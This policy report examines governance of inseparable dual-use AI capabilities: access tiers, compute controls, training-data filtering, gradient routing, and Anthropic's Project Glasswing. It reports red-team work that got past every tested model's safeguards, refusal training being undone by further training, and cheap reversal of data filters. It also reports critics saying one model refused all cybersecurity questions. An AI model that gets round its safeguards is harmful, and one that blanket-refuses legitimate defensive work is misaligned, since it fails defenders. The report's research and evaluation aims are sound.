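# Governing Access and Computing Power for AI Capabilities That Help Attackers and Defenders Alike

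## What makes a capability inseparable, and what can still be controlled

Policy writers call an AI model's ability a dual-use capability if it serves both protection and harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both the people who maintain that software and a thief. The capability is inseparable if nobody can remove the harmful use from the model without losing much of the useful one. When a capability is inseparable, companies and governments have to decide who may use the model, how to release it, and who gets the computing power (compute) to train and run it. These decisions matter most for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026, many of these decisions concerned cybersecurity. In the first half of that year, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began to reserve their models' strongest cybersecurity abilities for verified or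 chosen users.

### Finding and proving a flaw

In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that found security flaws (vulnerabilities) in widely used open-source software and proved they were real, with no human help. Under the rules described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a system had to prove a flaw by producing an input that made the program behave abnormally, for instance crash. This proof earned one or two points. A patch, a change to the code that closes the flaw and leaves the program working, earned three to six, because the organisers set the points by how much each result helps a software developer.

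Anthropic's researchers test their own models in much the same way. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with a demonstration and the steps to reproduce it. Another run of the model judged whether the bug was real and worth attention. One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a stranger crash the machine by sending it a malformed network acknowledgement. That search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

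An attacker would have gone through all of these steps too. The malformed packet that convinces an OpenBSD maintainer also takes down a company's server. Their work differs only after the proof, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker develops the proof into an exploit, code that uses the flaw to crash or take over somebody else's machine.

The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them seems to have been a limit of one generation of models' skill, and it closed as models improved. Starting from flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. They had not trained the model for this, and attributed the change to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching.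 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and join those parts into a complete chain.

The defender's last step, publishing a patch, also helps attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's researchers measured how fast Mythos could turn public patches into working exploits. The first exploit for the core of Microsoft Windows took 31 minutes. Machines remain open to attack until their owners install the patch.

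### The same task, the same knowledge, the same general skill

The protective and harmful uses of finding security flaws can't be separated, because defenders and attackers need the same task done. A developer who withholds this capability from attackers also withholds it from defenders. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by leading AI laboratories, calls the use of language models in cybersecurity inherently dual-use.

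In biology, attackers and defenders often want different products but draw on the same knowledge. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that the knowledge used to develop a gene therapy may also be used to engineer a pathogen, and cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers inverted a model built to find medicines and obtained lethal compounds. According to OpenAI, general-purpose models that can reason over biological data or guide a laboratory experiment help drug developers, but could also help someone with little training recreate a biological threat, although that person would still need a laboratory and materials. Developers can at least try to leave some of this knowledge out of a model, though this can weaken the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that the genome model Evo 2 did poorly on viruses that infect humans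 after its makers withheld the genomes of those viruses and their relatives from training.

AI research is the most general case of an inseparable capability. A system that can write code, plan an experiment and interpret the result can speed up work on making models safe as well as work on making them more powerful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats both as likely effects of automation, but cautions that safety work may gain less because progress in it is harder to measure. Both uses depend on general competence at research, so there is no separate task to forbid or body of facts to withhold, and removing that competence would make the model worse overall.

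These kinds overlap. Finding flaws is a task attackers and defenders share, but in Mythos Preview the ability also grew out of general skill, so preventing it would have meant holding back the model's coding and reasoning as a whole. Inseparability is also a matter of degree, which depends on how much useful work is lost along with the harmful use.

Inseparability also leaves open which side gains more. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, regard AI systems as broadly neutral between the two but think attackers often have the easier job, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding them all. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, and cite as a precedent the fuzzer, a tool that throws random input at a program until it crashes. People feared that fuzzers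 would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The researchers concede that attackers could have the advantage for a while if laboratories release strong models carelessly. On either view, it matters a good deal who gets a strong model first.

### Judging the user as well as the output

A developer that runs a model for customers sees their requests and the model's answers, but seldom knows why they ask. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send that request before releasing a product, and so might an intruder who has copied somebody else's code. The right answer is the same for both, so a filter that inspects the answer can't tell which of them asked.

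Some requests have a clear purpose. OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with stealing credentials, for example, and honest users lose little as a result. When the purpose is ambiguous, a stricter filter blocks legitimate programmers as well as intruders. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier restrictions interfered with good-faith security work, and the company had already written in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severe damage to defensive uses.

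The developer therefore has to look outside the conversation and consider who the customer is, what work the customer does, and whether the owner of the system under test has agreed to the test. According to an OpenAI help page, the company's reviewers weigh factors including identity, trust, risk and intended use before they grant extra access. These checks can also fail, because a thief can steal an honest company's password and a vetted employee can misuse their access. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people get round access controls, that automated classifiers make errors and that human review can become perfunctory. It recommends layers of protection so that one failure does not open up the whole capability. Checking the user is one such layer, in addition to the filter and the refusal training.

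### Access, release and compute

If a developer cannot remove the harmful use from a model, the remaining options are to control access to the model, how it is released, and computing power.

Whoever runs the model controls access to it. While the weights (the numbers that make up a model) stay on servers the developer controls, the developer can accept or refuse customers, give some users more access than others, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do this from the first outside test until it retires the model. A government usually has to work through the developer, by law or by persuasion. Almost any access decision is reversible, but a customer who has already obtained a list of flaws or a finished exploit keeps it.

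Developers also choose how to release a model, but they make much of that choice at one moment, and once they publish the weights they permanently give up control of access. Corsi and colleagues contrast GPT-4, which OpenAI opened to approved developers first and to others in stages, with BLOOM, a language model whose makers published its weights and code. OpenAI could have slowed or halted its rollout at any stage, but BLOOM's makers could not recall copies that others had downloaded. Once people run a capable model on their own hardware, outsiders can no longer detect misuse, enforce guardrails or verify what the model is for, according to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*. Refusal training then offers little help because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a user can undo it with some further training on harmful examples. Keeping the weights closed does not fully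 contain a model's abilities either, since a rival can acquire some of them by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation.

Several groups control compute. Chipmakers sell it, cloud companies rent it out, governments license its export, and each laboratory divides its own stock among projects. Limiting compute is the only control in this section that works before a dangerous model exists, because training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips. Compute also matters once the model is running. OpenAI reports that people have drawn stronger cyber abilities out of existing models by using more compute on each task. A cloud company can reverse a decision about compute by ending a rental, and a laboratory can do so by reassigning its chips, but a government cannot easily recover chips that a foreign buyer has already installed.

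Even when compute controls work, they can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Export controls on chips can help with a frontier goal, such as limiting how many players can train the very best models. Stopping novices from ever getting help with hacking a power grid is a fixed-level goal, and the cost of reaching a fixed level drops steeply once somebody has reached it. Export controls will not stop a person with eight graphics processors in a basement. Toner compares the problem to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

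### Differential access

Access allows much finer distinctions than the other levers. A framework from May 2025 uses this for differential access, in which a developer gives some users more of a model's cyber capability than others to favour defenders, the people and organisations that protect software and networks. The framework is based on the criticism that developers tended to ask what harm a capability could do and rarely asked whether the defenders who needed it could safely adopt it. It offers three approaches, which blend gradually from one to the next as the risk rises.

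- Promote access suits modest capabilities, above all those that open models already match. The developer opens the model to everyone, or pushes it towards defenders with early access and subsidies, and accepts that it will have little oversight.
- Manage access suits the middle range and works by tiers. A maker of operating systems might get the model with minimal safeguards. A security researcher might get help in building an exploit that proves a flaw, though no plan of attack on a named target. The public gets a version with the dual-use abilities blocked. The price is a good deal of vetting and administration.
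- Deny by default is for the extreme case, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state. Only a few defenders get in. In one version nobody outside touches the model at all, and its operator stages mock attacks on other organisations as a service to them.

To choose among them, a developer first measures the model's skill in several areas of cybersecurity, on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest score becomes the model's overall score, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is rated 5. The developer then sets a goal, the narrower the better. The goal of "fewer flaws in open-source software" could justify access for almost anybody, whereas the goal of catching flaws early in development narrows the group to programmers and the platforms they work on.

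Next the developer grades possible recipients by maturity, meaning how securely and how well they could use the tool, and by criticality, meaning how much depends on them. Large operating-system makers rank high on both. A water utility is critical but may have almost no security staff, so it needs help along with access. An independent researcher ranks high on maturity but low on criticality, and so gets access later, though still before the general public. The developer chooses an approach based on both the model and the recipients, so it might release a high-risk model under managed access to security firms and infrastructure operators but not to small businesses.

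The score is the weak point because it is a proxy for real-world risk, which nobody can measure well. Two models with the same score could do very different amounts of damage depending on how quickly defenders patch. Strict access limits also carry a risk. If most defenders lack a capability and an attacker then steals or builds an equivalent, the attacker's targets will have had no chance to prepare. The framework's term for this is "offensive overhang", and it is the reason some defenders get access even under deny by default.

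### The adaptation buffer

Early access gives defenders time to prepare. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer, the interval between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During this interval, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can fix software and plan for recovery. In biology, they can screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. A society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, or by forecasting the capability sooner so that preparation starts earlier. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very fast or if power grid operators are slow to change their habits.

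One developer's limit protects the buffer only until another developer offers the same capability on easier terms. When OpenAI began to verify users in February 2026, it already expected many cyber-capable models from other providers, some with open weights. Such limits become less feasible as the number of developers grows, so *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urges societies to prepare for the spread of a capability as well as try to restrain it.

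## Attempts to build models without the dangerous part

Decisions about who may use a model would matter much less if developers could build one that never had the harmful ability. Researchers have tried this mainly in biology, and in autumn 2026 Chinese companies announced that they had done something similar in cybersecurity. A fair test compares two models that differ only in the attempted removal. The altered model should do badly on the unwanted subject and about as well as the unaltered one on everything else. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should also be hard for others to restore the missing ability.

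### Four methods

Developers train a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model's weights to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, and gives the model most of its knowledge. Shorter rounds of training then teach it to follow instructions.

In data filtering, the developer removes documents about the unwanted subject before pretraining so that the model never learns from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to identify those documents among hundreds of millions. Careful labelling costs too much at that scale, so developers rely on keyword lists and small classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). These miss some dangerous text and discard a good deal of harmless text. Dangerous passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents.

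Unlearning means training a pretrained model a little more to make it worse at an unwanted subject while preserving its other abilities. This takes little compute because the developer doesn't have to repeat the pretraining. However, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that many unlearning methods mask knowledge without removing it.

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines that knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Gradients are the corrections that training makes to the weights after each batch of examples. Shilov and colleagues, who refined the method, reserve a small share of the network for the subject. Training on text labelled as belonging to the subject corrects only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as harmless, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of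 the network learns to work without it. Training on text without a confident label corrects all the weights. After training, they delete the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too, so removing it also removes what the model learned from that text. Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia, which made training on everything else 6% slower.

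Refusal training and output filters leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, while an output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answers and blocks some of them. Both have improved. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards but several hours for a later generation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. It also saw less progress in protecting open-weight models, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported in December 2025.

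### Filtered training data in biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by pretraining several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The models had the same design and amount of training text, so differences between them came from the filter.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for key terms, which the team had used a language model to extract from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Documents with two or more of these terms went to the second stage, a classifier trained partly on examples that experts had labelled. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two of the terms and needed no further review, which kept the classifier's compute to an estimated 0.83% of that used in training.

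For most of pretraining, the team preferred to remove too much and discarded every document the keyword list caught, 8.42% of the total. Its two filtered versions differed only in a short final phase, in which the weaker filter kept documents that the keyword list had caught but the classifier classified as harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. They found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended.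 But circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles how the model processes harmful text, suppressed the knowledge further.

The team saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of reading, common sense and 53 academic and professional subjects. That is encouraging, though removing the documents is most likely to affect biologists doing legitimate work. The models were also modest, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered one got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

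Filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the dangerous knowledge, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than ten times what post-training methods such as unlearning survived. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Ordinary customers often retrain a model for their own work, so they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

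The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. A later estimate put the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is the real obstacle. The WMDP paper reports spending of over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. It is reasonable to hope that obtaining the text would be a barrier, but this has not been shown, because nobody has worked out how good the text would have to be.

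Filtered models could still use information they were given. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, the filtered models did well. A model connected to a search engine could therefore find some of what its developer had removed. The team notes that a person with the same search engine could look the material up without the model, so the model may add little help. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But every defence the team tried failed against a combination of attacks.

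The team also tried teaching its models false biology in the last phase of training. It found no convincing improvement over filtering, and some of the false documents even raised the models' scores.

### Later tests, at larger and smaller scales

In early 2026, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested removing individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models within their budget were too small to show dangerous abilities, and they tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

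Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered out whole documents, the equivalent was about one thirtieth of the compute. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in their scores on biology and other subjects. Rathi and Radford also addressed the worry that a model has to know a subject to recognise what it should refuse. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

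Filtering worked better on larger models in this experiment, and two others from 2026 found the same trend. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found it in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The paper suggests that a small model mostly learns how language works in general, which it can learn from any text, while a large model goes on to learn the specialist content that the filter removes. If the trend continues, frontier developers would get more from filtering than these researchers did, though frontier models are much larger than those tested. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes its newest model as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

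The least encouraging follow-up concerns specialised tools for biologists. Developers of such tools already filter the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, but there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to show how much the filtering achieved. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with other models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

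The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at viral proteins but about as good at other proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and their rankings were scored against laboratory measurements. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose substantially. The filtered models achieved 36% of that gain, compared with 99% of the corresponding gain on non-viral proteins.

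Performance fell mostly on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and barely changed on the mutation test for the family that includes influenza. A developer who looked only at the average score could believe that the filter worked for viruses where it had almost no effect. Further training restored the lost performance at every size, using at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

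Developers might make a model's ignorance of a dangerous subject harder to undo by training against that subject during pretraining, as well as filtering it out of the data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) interrupts normal training on filtered text with steps that worsen the model's predictions on the unwanted subject. With a model of 1 billion parameters, and medicine again standing in for the dangerous subject, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text to undo the result as with filtering alone. The gain is large, but the model was small and nobody has a strong reason to restore the medical knowledge it lacked.

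### Why cybersecurity is harder

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering out toxic text had not reliably made models safer in other researchers' experiments. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but fails on general tendencies. If they are right, attack skills are hard to filter out. Some of the knowledge is precise, such as the details of a known exploit, but much of the skill comes from understanding what code does, which a model learns from all the code it sees.

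Claude Mythos Preview is further evidence of this, since Anthropic's researchers reported that they had not trained it specifically to write exploits. This is a developer's account of its own model, and it doesn't specify how much hacking material was in the pretraining text. Still, a developer who deleted every exploit manual from the training data would probably keep most of the sources of that skill.

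The laboratory work on separation has hardly tested this. Roland and colleagues include cybersecurity among the subjects they remove, but they use research papers on the topic and measure how well the model predicts such papers, which is a very different task from finding software flaws. They also concede that clean separation may be impossible by any method where an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the routing technique, makes the same concession and claims only that routing might offer a better trade-off between what is lost and what is kept.

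### The Chinese releases of autumn 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error, while retaining general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

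Comparing the two versions was the right experiment, and the difference was small. The filtered model scored about nine tenths as high as the unfiltered one and still beat its predecessor. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the ability came from general coding skill, although a stricter filter might have removed more. The test also combined finding flaws, which defenders need, with exploiting them, so its single score can't show whether Moonshot reduced the attacker's ability and spared the defender's. To show that, the company would have to publish separate scores for finding, patching and exploiting flaws, for both versions.

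Tencent followed in November with Hy4. According to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company limited the cybersecurity material in training to "defensive" content and filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. Defensive material is hard to separate from offensive material. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission so that the owner can fix them, and defenders use reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) to analyse malicious software. A model trained without this material may be less useful to both.

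In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot combine reduced offensive abilities with better defensive ones. The same result in a comparison between one model and an otherwise identical unfiltered version would be strong evidence that the two abilities can be separated. However, Ding and Anderson give no scores for either ability, and the companies had a reason to advertise restraint because the Chinese government had just proposed banning exports of AI tools for attack. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

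No outside body had verified Moonshot's figures when The Indian Express published them. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3, providing an independent baseline reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One test used 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and awarded points for each stage of an exploit. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and never took full control of the target. The leading American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2% and took full control in 20 cases. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

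The same tests on K3.1 Pro would show how its attack skills compare with the older model's, but not how much of any difference is due to the filter, because Moonshot changed other things between the two models. To measure the filter's effect, the testers would also need Moonshot to lend them the unfiltered version.

The 81.0% does not show how durable the removal is. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. After that, anyone with enough hardware could train the model further, and the results in biology suggest that adding knowledge back costs far less than building the model did. A model that already codes well may need even less help to relearn this skill, though this is a guess based on how the skill seems to arise.

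### The cost of filtering answers instead

A company that keeps its weights private can leave the ability in the model and block the answers that would use it, but this also burdens honest users. Critics of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, complained that it refused cybersecurity questions of every kind. To the extent that they are right, the filter blocked defenders as well as attackers, and people who maintain software had to work without the model's help or use a competitor's model.

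A low overall rate of mistaken refusals can hide this problem. Wybitul cites a rate of around 0.5% of queries for Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for checking requests and answers. Most people who use a chatbot never ask about exploits, so a filter could keep its overall rate very low and still wrongly refuse a large share of security professionals. The useful figure would be the rate among legitimate security questions.

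Output filters have one practical advantage over methods that change training. A developer can adjust them in days or switch them off for a particular customer, whereas data removed before pretraining is hard to restore.

### Tying separation to the user

Wybitul's proposal uses that flexibility to handle requests with an ambiguous purpose, which Wybitul calls the grey zone. Current systems guess the purpose from the conversation, where a dishonest user can make one up. Wybitul would have systems refuse grey-zone requests by default and open particular subjects to users who have proved something about themselves outside the conversation.

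The provider divides a field into content categories with the help of experts. In the paper's pathogen biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for gene editing require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. While the model answers, the system checks whether the answer falls into a restricted category and whether the user has clearance for it. If the user lacks clearance, the system refuses and tells them which check would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases, it can let the model answer, but log the exchange and add a safety review before the user sees anything.

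The scheme looks like a clear gain for honest users if it applies only to requests that a provider already refuses, because they can verify themselves or accept the refusal as before. But it imposes a new burden if it applies to questions that anyone can ask today. Wybitul estimates, from a million conversations with Claude, that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogen biology would affect about 0.85% of them. The share could be far higher in cybersecurity if the rule had to cover every request to examine code.

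The technical separation happens where the system has to recognise a restricted answer. Wybitul considers three ways of doing this. A provider could train a separate model for each level of clearance, which is robust but too expensive. It could use an ordinary output filter, which is practical but often less capable than the model it monitors. Or it could confine each restricted subject to its own module inside one model and flag answers that activate that module. An attacker who suppressed the module to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge stored in it. This last design was purely theoretical in 2025.

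Roland and colleagues have since built something close to it. During pretraining, they add a small module to the model for each restricted subject and use gradient routing to direct what the model learns about that subject into its module. The provider then switches on only the modules a customer is cleared to use, so there is no misuse detector to evade. They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. It performed about as well as five separately filtered models and cost a fifth as much to train. In principle, the four modules can be switched on in sixteen different combinations after a single training run.

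The modules also worked better than data filtering when labels were poor. When the team labelled only half of the training data, its model with the modules removed was as weak on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data matched one that had completed 85%. Both kept much of their ability on those subjects, which suggests that labelling errors could seriously weaken either method for a real developer. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

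*Deep Ignorance* describes a simpler idea for models that stay on the developer's servers. A filtered model can still use information it is given, which is a weakness of filtering in a public model. A provider hosting the model could make use of this ability by connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted user logs in.

The title of Wybitul's paper is bolder than its argument, which the paper calls a high-level proposal. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs, in which case dividing it into categories won't help. Researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. The scheme depends on a provider who can check each user, so it offers no protection once the full weights are public.

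### Separation by domain

Separating dangerous capabilities from useful ones works best when the dangerous part is a body of facts and the developer keeps control of the model. Virology and other specialist areas of biology fit this description fairly well. A developer can leave the facts out with little measured loss of performance in other subjects, and can restore them for people it trusts. The evidence comes from models far smaller than frontier models, and more from knowledge questions than from laboratory work.

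In open-weight biology models, dangerous capabilities can be partly separated from useful ones. Filtering the training data makes misuse harder, and the effect survives ordinary retraining, so it is worth doing. It won't stop a competent group that has the right data, and in protein models the protection varies greatly between virus families.

Nobody has yet demonstrated a model that is much worse at cyberattack but equally good at cyberdefence. Moonshot's figures show that filtering can lower a combined score somewhat. A demonstration is even further off for AI research ability, which none of these experiments tried to remove.

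## Anthropic's chosen list of users for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because the model was too good at breaking into software. Instead, it gave the model to a group of organisations it had picked, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This was close to "deny by default" in the differential access framework, since a few dozen defenders got the full capability and everyone else had to wait.

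### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects could apply through a separate scheme.

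The partners were to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to scan source code, test compiled programs whose source they could not see, secure the computers on their networks and stage mock attacks. Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have similar models and that some might release them carelessly, so defenders should use the time before that happened (the adaptation buffer).

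Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An equal split among about 50 organisations would give each $2 million, enough for at least 100 searches like the one that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

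Anthropic meant the list to be temporary. It wanted to sell models of this strength to everyone eventually, but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards on a weaker model.

### Independent tests of the capability

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as formidable, so outside tests matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The tested model starts with a foothold inside the network.

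AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

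Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With only ten attempts, some of the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the April version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

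Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network, because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but declined to say whether it could beat a good defence. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

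The May tests also suggest that the head start was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's score from a month earlier.

### Flaws found and flaws patched

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

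CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches have been released so far. That is about 7 patches for every 100 flaws, but the ratio is a rough guide at best because one patch can close several flaws.

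Outsiders cannot check most of this. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, nothing appears in Anthropic's public records. The open-source scans are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count. Its models produce a list of candidate flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate and judges how serious it is, and a confirmed flaw goes to the project's maintainers with a written report. Anthropic also sends some candidates to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

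The table compares the 22 May count quoted by Openwall (2026) with the count Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

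The share of flaws patched rose from 6% to 12%, while the number left open tripled. According to the May update, 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported had been patched. Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher, counting just 217 fixes against 37,966 findings. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the 37,966 are candidates, most of which no maintainer has seen. VulnCheck also counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's headline count for the same date was 629 patches. Cornelißen checked the criticism against Anthropic's numbers and found it partly correct and partly based on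 a misreading.

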